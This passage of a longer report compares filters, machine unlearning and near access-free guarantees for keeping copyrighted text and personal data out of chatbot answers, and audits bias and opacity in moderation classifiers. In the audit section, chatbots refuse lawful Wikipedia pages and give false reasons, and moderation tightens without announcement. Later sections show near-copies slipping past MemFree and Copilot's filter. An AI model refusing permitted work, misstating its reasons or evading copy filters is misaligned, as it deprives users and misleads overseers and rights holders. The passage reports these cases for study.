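The developer sets the balance between forgetting and preservation with the weights λ_f and λ_r. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's error on the forget set, which can make its writing worse in general. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates for a passage as the model becomes less likely to produce it. Other methods scramble the model's internal response to a subject or train it to refuse questions about it.

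None of these methods guarantees removal. Developers usually judge success by asking the model questions, which tests its outputs but doesn't establish what the weights still contain.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas and colleagues proposed a guarantee for copyright. A court can find infringement only if the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. The guarantee therefore compares the deployed model with a safe model that never had access to the work. The deployed model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution stays within k bits of the safe model's.

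They offer two ways to measure the distance. The stricter one takes the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for any output and expresses it as a power of 2. It follows that:

probability of copying ≤ 2^k × probability that the safe model produces the same text by chance

Suppose there are only three ways to end the speech for Lindqvist. The numbers are invented, and the chance of producing the verse by accident is far higher than it would be for a real song.

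| Ending | Safe model | Deployed model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An original toast | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |
| A proverb | 0.499 | 0.568 | 1.1 |
| The protected verse | 0.001 | 0.032 | 32 |

The largest ratio is 32, or 2^5, so the deployed model is 5-near access-free on this prompt. If the developer promised only k = 10, the limit on the verse's probability would be 1,024 × 0.001, which is more than 1, so the model could print the verse every time without breaking the promise.

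The numbers are much better for a long text, because a model that was not trained on a song is extremely unlikely to write 28 consecutive words of it. To build a near access-free model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves so that each protected work is in only one of them, and train a model on each half. One of the two models has therefore not been trained on the work a claimant names. The service then discards outputs to which the full model assigns a much higher probability than either half-model does. This fails if copies of the song are in both halves, so the developer still has to find the duplicates.

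The definition does not suit personal data. If a safe model would guess Lindqvist's house number with probability 1 in 128, a budget of 7 bits lets the deployed model give it every time. The definition also doesn't answer the objection about the weights. Vyas and colleagues note that a model could encode its whole training set and still satisfy their criterion, as long as it never outputs anything too similar to a protected work. Such a model would completely violate differential privacy.

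*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable word-for-word copying. The guarantee covers only a single prompt that is independent of the training data, so it does not apply to a series of prompts, or even to one prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

#### What a published budget certifies

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) applies the idea without retraining. A safe model trained on openly licensed text runs beside a stronger, riskier one. For each token, the service starts from the safe model's probabilities and shifts them towards the risky model's as far as a budget allows. Operators can choose the budget and do not need the original training data.

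Vijayavallabh's paper, from May 2026, examines what such a budget guarantees. It measures budgets in nats, units of about 1.44 bits, and compares them with a work's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the safe model writes the work by chance. When the budget is at least as large as the surprisal, the guarantee places no limit on how likely the model is to output that work. The table above gives a small example, in which the verse had a surprisal of about 10 bits and a budget of 10 bits allowed it every time.

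In anchored decoding, the budget grows with each token. At its developers' setting of 3 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a budget of 600 nats. The 64-token protected passages in the test had a median surprisal of 204.8 nats, and the budget exceeded the surprisal of all 758, so the certificate covered none of them. A 300-word speech would have a budget of about 1,200 nats, and nothing in the certificate prevents the service from using most of it on one verse.

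A smaller budget gives only a weak guarantee. At 0.5 nats per token, the certificate still allows a 63% chance that a given 50-token stretch appears, partly because anchored decoding limits the average divergence, whereas the calculation in the table limited the largest ratio. At this setting, the language models used as judges also found the answers no better than those of the safe model alone.

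Text doesn't necessarily leak when its certificate is void. Across nine pairs of models, near-verbatim copying began only when the budget per token approached the passages' surprisal per token. In more than 100,000 budgeted runs, the service never exceeded its budget. The accounting was correct, but a customer would be wrong to read "certified" as "protected".

Vijayavallabh also tests a budget that does not grow with the length of the answer. The safe model writes, for example, 64 complete drafts and the service picks one. The answer must be one of these drafts, so any given text is at most 64 times as likely as under the safe model alone. For the same 50-token stretch, the limit is about 1 in 10^67. No protected passage came through nearly word for word, even when the program choosing the draft was set to look for one. But on a server running only the safe model, this cost 21.8 times as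 much as anchored decoding, and the answer can never be better than the safe model's best draft. None of the configurations combined a guarantee that outsiders could check with good answers, acceptable cost and a practical number of queries.

### Filters and unlearning on the same test

CoTaEval, a benchmark Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was the first to compare filters with unlearning as ways to take down copyrighted text. For the memorisation test, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on news articles, gave it the beginning of an article and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. They also asked the model about facts in the articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts and a good method should preserve the model's knowledge of them.

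The win rate in the table is the probability that a method copies less than another method chosen at random, across eight measures of similarity. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The F1 score for facts runs from 0 to 100.

| Method | Win rate | MMLU | Facts from blocked articles (F1) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 35.3% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to infringe | 54.1% | 34.0% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
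| MemFree | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 35.3% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent | 30.3% | 27.9% | 26.9 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: gradient difference | 64.1% | 15.8% | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: KL minimisation | 61.4% | 17.6% | 16.9 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: preference optimisation | 66.2% | 33.1% | 28.3 | 1.00 |

MemFree is a matching filter that blocks tokens as the model writes. R-CAD finds the blocked text closest to the request and makes the words suggested by that text less likely. R-CAD's F1 score is 40.5 if it stays inactive when users ask about facts, but falls to 5.7 if the lookup finds the article every time.

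Three of the four unlearning methods prevented copying better than anything else, but had serious side effects. Two methods scored below 20% on MMLU, worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Preference optimisation did the least harm to general knowledge but still lost about 30% of the facts. Wei and colleagues also had to search at length for settings that worked at all.

In a second test, the protected text came from a document supplied with the request, as it would after a web search. Unlearning does not apply there because the text was never in the weights, but MemFree can still be used. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised the win rate on news from 15.9% to 62.8%.

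These results are dated, and newer methods can intervene inside a model without retraining it. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal state into many separate features. It selects the 1,000 features that respond most to copyrighted text relative to general text, and sets them to zero whenever they become strongly active. The next table gives the paper's average win rates on CoTaEval's news and books, and its MMLU scores, for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

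| Method | Gemma, news | Gemma, books | Gemma, MMLU | Llama, news | Llama, books | Llama, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.9% | 6.8% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 8.7% | 63.5% |
| Instruction | 25.3% | 28.0% | 67.0% | 24.7% | 21.4% | 63.2% |
| MemFree | 64.5% | 49.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 54.8% | 62.8% |
| R-CAD | 64.1% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 66.9% | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| SCOPE | 71.7% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 68.5% | 63.1% |

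The results in the two tables cannot be compared, because a win rate depends on the competing methods, and Zhang and colleagues used fewer similarity measures and did not include unlearning. A win rate of 70% also does not mean that a method removed 70% of the copying.

SCOPE did best on every measure of copying and lost at most 0.6 points on MMLU. It is less clear that the features it suppresses have anything to do with copyright. When Zhang and colleagues interpreted them, they found concepts such as dialogue between characters and changes of plot, which also appear in novels that are out of copyright. The method also needs access to the model's internal state and doesn't change the weights, so someone who copies the weights gets the model without SCOPE or the filter.

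### Can unlearning now meet a request?

People who favour filters reply that no method of changing the model itself can yet remove what it has learned about a person or from a work on request, quickly and without other damage. The unlearning results from 2024 support this view, but those from 2026 are better, at least in limiting the damage.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the best result in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They made models forget four subjects one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each subject had 25 facts, and a fact counted as forgotten only if no version of any question elicited it, including indirect questions that did not name the subject. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, their method, JensUn++, reduced the share of these facts that the model knew from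 95% to 3%. Accuracy on everything the model was supposed to keep fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. It fell most on closely related facts, such as other facts about the Challenger shuttle, where it went from 44.0% to 38.7%. On another small model, it fell from 38.7% to 29.3%.

The stricter questions also cast doubt on earlier successes. RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to a subject, seemed to leave the model with only 4% of the Challenger facts after training on a simpler dataset, but reversed and indirect questions recovered all the facts.

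JensUn++ trains the model to refuse with a sentence such as "I am unable to verify this information." In Bogen and colleagues' terms, this is suppression, although it happens inside the model. It is also laborious. For each subject, Peleg and colleagues prepared about 750 training questions on the facts to be forgotten, as well as questions on other subjects related to it to varying degrees, whereas adding Marta Lindqvist to a blocklist takes a minute. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to a leading commercial chatbot.

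Other tests from 2026 show more damage or less forgetting:

- In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), NPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the material to be forgotten by 22.9 points and its score on the material to be kept by 15.8. Gradient difference cost only 1.5 points on the second but achieved only 6.3 on the first.
- With NPO in *ShadowBench* (2026), the Qwen3-8B model repeated much less when asked about a subject by name, but its accuracy on hidden associations was still 65%, down from 100%. Llama 3 forgot more, at the cost of severe damage to the model as a whole.
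- *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found no method that combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and preserved ability. RMU kept 99.2% of the model's usefulness and failed to remove the knowledge.
- *PreUnlearn* (2026) found that the damage shrinks with distance from the target but does not vanish, and that it varies a good deal between forget sets even with identical settings. A developer cannot test one request and assume that the next will go equally well.

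*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the UNLEARN method met the forgetting criterion of TOFU, a standard benchmark of invented authors, on three models whose abilities stayed close to the original. A model meets the criterion if a statistical test cannot tell it from one that never saw the data. As the paper's title indicates, this does not establish privacy. Peleg and colleagues add that benchmarks of this type first train a model on the material and then remove it, whereas a real person's data are mixed in with everything else the model has learned.

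*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found that the unlearning method NPO cut exact matches with the protected stories to zero but left some similarity of expression, which can also infringe copyright under EU law. Unlearning may even weaken a defence, because a properly attributed quotation can be lawful, but a loose imitation does not count as a quotation. The paper concludes that unlearning reduces the risk but does not guarantee compliance.

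The reply still holds for removal, but it is weaker on damage than it was, because training a small model not to discuss a subject now lowers its accuracy elsewhere by only a few points. Xu and colleagues add a problem that better training will not solve. A deployed service also keeps information in search indexes, caches and the stored memories of agents, so an address removed from the weights can come back through a search.

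Refusal training has one advantage over a filter, because anyone who downloads the model's weights gets the refusals too. Further training can bring suppressed knowledge back, even when the new data are unrelated, but in the sequential test by Peleg and colleagues, the first three subjects stayed forgotten on the Llama model while it learned to refuse the fourth. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has good reason to use such methods despite their faults.

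## The view that a filter inherits the known faults of trained classifiers

People who want the problem fixed in the data or the model complain that a filter leaves it there. Other critics object to the filter itself. A filter that has to interpret text, and can't just look it up in a list, is usually a trained classifier, and researchers were documenting the faults of trained classifiers years before chatbots became popular. The critics' argument has three steps:

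1. If a company relies on a filter to stay within the law, the lawfulness of its service depends on a classifier's decisions.
2. Trained classifiers make more mistakes with some people's language than with others', give no usable reasons for their decisions, and often go into service after weak testing.
3. Placing a classifier over a language model cures none of these faults.

If all three are right, a company's compliance is no more even-handed, explicable or well tested than its classifier.

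After a meeting of about forty computer scientists and lawyers, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) likewise wrote in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* that generative AI "inherits essentially all of the issues" of machine learning in general. If a language model that answers yes or no, such as a guard model, replaces a purpose-built classifier, any legal issue that the classifier raised remains.

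Critics object to each step of this argument. A company that uses a matching filter can deny that its compliance depends on a trained classifier. A company that combines a classifier with other checks, as GOV.UK Chat does, can say that its compliance depends only partly on the classifier. Vendors of newer guard models dispute the list of faults, since their models cover many more languages and some can write out their reasons. Defenders of filters also argue that using a separate classifier does help, because outsiders can test a narrow classifier more easily than the language model it filters.

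### Unequal errors

The best-known evidence concerns African American English. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of this dialect correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets reproduced the correlation and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or its author identified as African American. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the examples. In the same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

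Two studies from 2021 examined the question in language models. Albert Xu and colleagues, in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested several ways of making a model's text less toxic, including the classifier-guided method GeDi. They found that detoxification damaged the text most when the input was in African American English or mentioned a minority. Johannes Welbl and colleagues, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found that fairly simple measures reduced toxicity scores but made the models worse at handling texts about marginalised groups and texts in those groups' dialects. After the strongest measures, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained, as one would expect when violations become rare and most flags are mistakes.

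These studies used an older generation of toxicity classifiers. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), the most widely used of them, Google's Perspective, is being phased out, and platforms are replacing it with language models, so the question is whether those models do better.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. Two of the services were from Google, and the others were from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. One of Google's flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. The researchers also swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences and measured how much each word contributed to the scores. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black". All five missed much of the hate speech that avoids slurs, especially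 when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people, and they wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs (slurs that the targeted group has adopted for its own use) and replies that argue against hate.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, concentrated on lawful text and included descriptions of films and television shows, which are closer to what a chatbot writes. They divided the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for all texts. If a filter wrongly flags 4% of all acceptable texts and 6% of those about disability, the ratio is 1.5. Across five services, texts about seven of nine identity groups were wrongly flagged more often than other text. The exceptions were texts about straight people and Christians. The mistakes followed stereotypes, and the services tended, for instance, to flag disability as self-harm and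 religions other than Christianity as hate or violence.

They also made fewer mistakes of this sort on text typical of generative AI than on short posts by users. This is some evidence against the claim that a classifier's faults stay the same when it filters a language model's outputs. A chatbot mostly writes standard English, so its answers will rarely contain dialect unless the user asks for a story or a speech in one. The filter will still penalize certain subjects, such as disability, because chatbots' answers discuss them too.

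#### Guard models in eleven languages

Developers now advertise guard models as covering up to 119 languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested three of these models, along with a toxicity classifier and a list of offensive words, on published test sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Some sentences were hateful but contained no slur or swear word. Others were harmless but looked hateful, for instance because they quoted an insult to reject it.

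The next table gives results for the larger version of Qwen3Guard and for PolyGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen hateful sentence above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC does not depend on the threshold. The last column shows how accurate individual native speakers were, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences.

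| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
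| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Both models flagged harmless sentences least often in Hindi, but they could barely tell hate from harmless text in that language. A vendor that published only false positive rates could therefore present Hindi speakers as the best-treated customers. In Arabic, PolyGuard had its highest false positive rate and missed almost three times as much hate as in any other language except Hindi.

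A more capable model did not close the gap. Average AUC in the other nine languages was 0.65 with the smallest Qwen3Guard and 0.81 with the larger one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. In 51 of the 55 combinations of filter and language, the filter did clearly worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where native speakers called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

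The rates in the table are far higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic, because the test consists of hard cases. The guard models were also built to check requests to chatbots, which is a different task from the one tested here. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that sells a rival kind of detection, though the test includes none of its products. These limitations are less likely to explain the differences between languages, since the test used the same types of sentence for every filter in every language, and native speakers handled the Arabic and Hindi ones well.

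Papers on other guard models describe similar gaps. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every model family scored highest in English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes multilingual training data designed to stop a non-Latin script from raising the "unsafe" score by itself, and reports both error rates by language. *IndicGuard* (2026) found that training on local data made filters for Indian languages considerably more robust. Testing by language can still miss differences within a language, as *TWGuard* (2026) points out for the Chinese used in Taiwan.

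Recent work on dialect mostly concerns other kinds of classifier. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that emotion-detection models wrongly found more anger and disgust, and less joy, in African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to produce better ones. The reward models' accuracy was 4% lower on average for African American English than for white mainstream English, and they steered conversations towards white mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English. So a developer who trains the chatbot to comply instead of using a filter may be relying on a classifier with the same bias.

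Most of these tests measure hate speech and toxicity, which are only a small part of what the law covers. Matching filters don't interpret dialect, so they can't misread it, although detectors of personal data recognise some names better than others. Where the law prohibits hate speech, missed violations matter more for compliance than false alarms. A company that reports one average recall for all its customers will overstate its compliance in Arabic.

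### Secret rules, secret thresholds, missing reasons and silent blocks

Critics who call filters opaque may have any of four complaints in mind, and a company can fix one without touching the others.

The rule a filter applies may be secret or undefined. GOV.UK Chat keeps the wording of its output rules private for security reasons. WildGuard, a guard model from the research institute AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it, and it labels a text only as harmful or not harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3, in contrast, follows a public standard that defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race.

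Chance and Chang checked whether such filters follow their own rules. They used 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the group concerned. A reclaimed slur doesn't demean anyone under the public definition, but Llama Guard still flagged many of the posts that used one, most often for the racial and the homophobic slur. WildGuard flagged every one. Over the whole set of posts, no system scored above 0.30 against the annotators on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, while a filter that receives only the post can't determine who wrote it. But a filter in a real service has the same limitation, and publishing the rule does not remove it.

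The threshold at which a filter blocks text may be secret. OpenAI describes the categories of its moderation service and returns a score for each, but according to Chance and Chang, the score that leads to a block is not visible. IBM is more open about its thresholds. According to its *AI guardrails to filter content*, the threshold for personal data is fixed at 0.8, while customers can set the one for hate, abuse and profanity anywhere between 0 and 1. A customer who wants stricter filtering of home addresses therefore cannot get it by changing the threshold. The customer also cannot work out from the 0.8 threshold how many addresses will get through, because that depends on how the classifier assigns its scores, and would have to test the filter to find out.

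A classifier that ranks texts well can still miss most of what it should catch if its threshold is badly chosen. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective had an AUC of 83% on a set of mostly subtle hate speech, so it ranked the texts fairly well. At the threshold they used, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. The researchers ask vendors to give better guidance on setting thresholds and to be more open about the limits of their services. Only Amazon had disclosed what type of model it used.

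#### Do a guard model's written reasons count as an explanation?

A filter may also give no explanation for its decision. Google's ShieldGemma, for instance, returns only a probability. Other guard models output written explanations, and whether that helps depends on what people expect an explanation to do.

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation added to an opaque model cannot always agree with the model, because if it did, the model would be unnecessary. People who rely on the explanation will therefore sometimes get a false account of the decision. Rudin instead recommends models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules. She argues that these are not generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. In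 one of her examples, three rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use.

A guard model's written reasons do not meet this standard. They are more output from the same opaque network, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached the verdict. Chance and Chang found signs that such reasons may not. When they added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, the models' reasons used many words from those definitions, whichever verdict the models gave. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in the reasons for calling one of the slurs derogatory. The definitions changed the reasons more than the decisions. Models that gave different verdicts also gave very similar reasons.

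The word list that Sabadin and colleagues tested meets Rudin's standard of interpretability, since anyone can see which word triggered a flag. But it was at best slightly better than chance at separating hateful sentences from harmless ones in any language, and in English it was worse than chance. Rudin's claim about accuracy applied to data such as ages and convictions, and single words are poor features when the same word can be an insult or a greeting. For copied text and blocked names, where the filter only needs to find exact words, a matching filter meets her standard with little loss of accuracy.

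Written reasons can still help a person reviewing the decision. If a guard model cites a rule against disclosing home addresses and the text contains no address, the reviewer can overturn the verdict without knowing how the model reached it.

#### Blocks that nobody announces

A user may not find out that a filter has intervened. IBM's guardrails leave the notice "[Potentially harmful text removed]" but give no specific reason. If a service uses rejection sampling or reranking, the user sees an ordinary reply. The methods that interfere least with the conversation are therefore the hardest to notice and challenge.

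Users may also get a stricter service than developers do. In October 2025, *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, both on the web and through the programming interface (API). GPT-4o, used as the judge, found signs of moderation in 18% of each product's web answers, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. Neither company had disclosed a difference. The exact figures are unreliable, because human and automated judges agreed only slightly on which answers had been moderated. A separate classifier also found more moderation on the web, but put the rates at 82% there and 58% through the API. The experiment cannot show whether a filter, hidden instructions or the model itself caused the difference, and an ordinary user cannot tell either.

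### Who can appeal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a retirement speech for a music teacher named Marta Lindqvist. Another woman with the same name has asked for her data to be erased, and the company has put the name on its blocklist, so the filter withholds the speech. The user may see a short notice, and the company's software receives a code and may keep a log, but nobody tells the music teacher that the chatbot can no longer mention her.

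Social media users in the EU have stronger rights. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's post as illegal or against its terms must normally send that user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts and the legal or contractual ground, disclose any use of automated means, and explain how to challenge the decision. All but the smallest online platforms must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and they may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts.

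These duties concern information that a user has provided, but the company's own model wrote the speech for Lindqvist, so the duty to give reasons does not fit the case well. Companies could offer the same protections voluntarily, with a notice giving the category of the problem and a button that sends the answer to a person. The notice would have to leave out the fact that "Marta Lindqvist" was on a blocklist, because that would reveal that someone of that name had asked for erasure.

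A single mistaken refusal by a chatbot is arguably less serious than a social network's mistaken deletion of something a person wrote, because the chatbot only declines to provide something, and the user can rephrase the request or go elsewhere. This argument is weaker when the filter repeatedly blocks the same people, or when one mistake has lasting effects. IBM warns that its Granite Guardian filter, which checks users' messages, takes the whole conversation into account, so after one flagged message every later message in that chat fails too. A user whose harmless first message was wrongly flagged has to start a new chat, and is unlikely to know why.

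A user who is refused a lawful answer by one chatbot may not be able to get it from another either. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) repeats a warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which one dominant model sets moderation norms everywhere. If competing chatbots use the same filter, they will all withhold the same lawful answer. At present, filters differ so much that the outcome depends heavily on the vendor, which Chance and Chang regard as a governance problem in itself.

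### Audits from outside

Outside researchers can look for patterns in the decisions even if individuals cannot see or challenge them. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system that repeats the same test every week or two. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and asked chatbots to repeat each page. They also sent the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation service, a separate classifier. Because they kept the same version of every page, a change in the results had to come from the model, the filter or chance.

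Refusals ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The moderation service flagged 2.4% of pages, mostly for violence, including a passage from Joe Biden's biography about the car accident that killed his first wife and his daughter. The chatbots' stated reasons for refusing were unreliable. GPT-4.1 often said a page was too long, although it repeated hundreds of longer ones. It sometimes cited copyright, but Wikipedia's licences allow anyone to copy the text with attribution.

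Some changes were not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%. The GPT-5 figure represents only two pages, and chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion had also risen, so the researchers checked by running several pages through it another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page. They concluded that moderation of the subject had probably become stricter, but they could only speculate about why.

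The moderation service, by contrast, did not change between OpenAI's published updates. This supports the reply that a separate classifier is easier to audit than the language model it filters. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) gives another reason. A classifier's output often corresponds directly to a decision about a person, which existing discrimination law can address, whereas measurements of bias in free text vary widely. For example, an auditor can count how often a filter blocks lawful answers about Muslims and about Christians, but would find it much harder to measure whether a chatbot writes about both groups with equal respect.

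Even so, the audit has to be large. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter has the same 10% error rate in each of ten languages, a test with 100 texts per language would still show, on average, a gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and the worst language by chance. An auditor needs about 200 texts per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate, and about 800 if that rate is 15%. Every further category multiplies the number of texts needed. Some of the services that Hartmann and colleagues audited accepted only one query a second, and for two of them the analysis of individual words took two weeks of continuous requests. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that several auditors share the work and pool their statistics.

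The reply holds when outsiders can send their own texts straight to the filter, receive a fixed set of labels or scores, and know which version and threshold the service uses. Open guard models such as Qwen3Guard meet the first two conditions because an auditor can run them independently, but the operator still has to disclose the version and threshold. The reply is much weaker when outsiders can reach the filter only through a chatbot, because they see the combined effect of model and filter. It is also weak when the filter is a general-purpose language model with a secret prompt, as in GOV.UK Chat, because outsiders cannot reproduce the filter even though its task is narrow.

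Finding a fault is also easier than correcting it. In their test, Chance and Chang could not adjust Llama Guard or WildGuard through the prompt. When they added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it gave lower harm scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it had become more lenient towards slurs in general and more likely to miss real abuse of the people the change was meant to help.

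## Can a filter catch copied text?

A filter can most easily avoid the faults of trained classifiers when it checks for copied text, because a program can search for copies without interpreting the text. A matching filter catches nearly all exact copies of the works in its index. It does much worse with near-copies, and it cannot determine whether a copy is unlawful.

### Looking up every run of words

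The operator of a matching filter first builds the index with a program that stores every run of n consecutive words or tokens in each protected text, where n is a fixed number. Engineers call such a run an n-gram. The 28-word verse in Marta Lindqvist's retirement speech contains 19 runs of ten words: words 1 to 10, words 2 to 11, and so on to words 19 to 28. When the chatbot writes an answer, the filter splits it into runs of the same length and looks up each one. If the song is in the index and the speech repeats the verse exactly, the filter finds all 19.

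Storing the n-grams as text takes a lot of space, because most words appear in ten of them. A Bloom filter takes less. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store an n-gram, the program feeds it to several hash functions, formulas that each turn a text into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the program computes its positions again. If any of the bits there is 0, the n-gram was not stored, so the filter never misses a stored n-gram. If all of them are 1, the n-gram was probably stored, but other n-grams may have set the same bits, so the filter sometimes reports a match by mistake.

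How often this happens depends on the size of the row. With m bits, k hash functions and N stored n-grams, the program sets a bit kN times, and any given bit stays 0 with a probability of about e^(−kN/m). A new n-gram causes a false alarm only if all k of its bits are 1:

false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

With 10 bits per stored n-gram and 7 hash functions, kN/m is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. The false positive rate is then about (1 − 0.497)^7, or 0.8%.

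The false-positive rate of about 0.8% is for one lookup, and a 300-word speech of about 400 tokens needs 391 lookups if the window is ten tokens long. If the errors are independent, a filter that blocks the whole answer after a single hit would block about 96% of entirely original speeches. Doubling both the bits per n-gram and the number of hash functions squares the rate, to about 0.007%, and reduces the share of blocked speeches to below 3%. The operator can also compare each hit with the original text before blocking anything.

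*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect with a Bloom filter whose false-positive rate was set to about 1%. The filter was used to check the reference summaries from a collection of scientific papers. It flagged 1.4% of the ten-token runs, little more than chance alone would produce, but 87% of the summaries contained at least one flagged run.

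### MemFree and the copies it lets through

MemFree, Ippolito and colleagues' method, can tolerate these false alarms because each one rules out only a single token. Whenever the model proposes a token, the program checks the ten-token run that would end with it. If the Bloom filter returns a match, the program sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. One processor core can make 10,000 of these checks in about 50 milliseconds. Most 50-token passages needed fewer than five changes.

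The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, an open model trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They stored only the runs that occur at least ten times in the Pile, which the model was most likely to have memorised. This filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas storing every run would have taken 40.5. When they prompted the 6-billion-parameter version with the beginnings of passages from the Pile, it continued more than 12,000 of them word for word without MemFree. With MemFree it did so for four, all too rare to be in the filter.

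Near-copies did get through the filter. When MemFree rules out the tenth token of a memorised passage, the model may write "&" for "and" and then continue the passage, because the surrounding words still make the rest of it likely. If the model changed only the 10th and 20th words of the Lindqvist verse, the longest unbroken run would be nine words, so none of the 19 stored runs would remain. Anyone who knew the song would still recognise the verse.

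By 2022, GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, had a filter to block code that matched existing code. When Ippolito and colleagues gave Copilot widely copied text to complete, it sometimes changed the capitalization or spacing or made small mistakes, and the filter let the result through. They had not designed these prompts to defeat the filter. Other prompts, which asked for the text in a different style, also produced near-copies.

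Counting only exact matches also understates how much a model has memorised. Ippolito and colleagues treated a continuation as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1. By that standard, models without a filter had memorised up to twice as many passages as exact matching found. The researchers warn that a fixed cutoff may include some texts that a reader would not call copies and miss others that a reader would.

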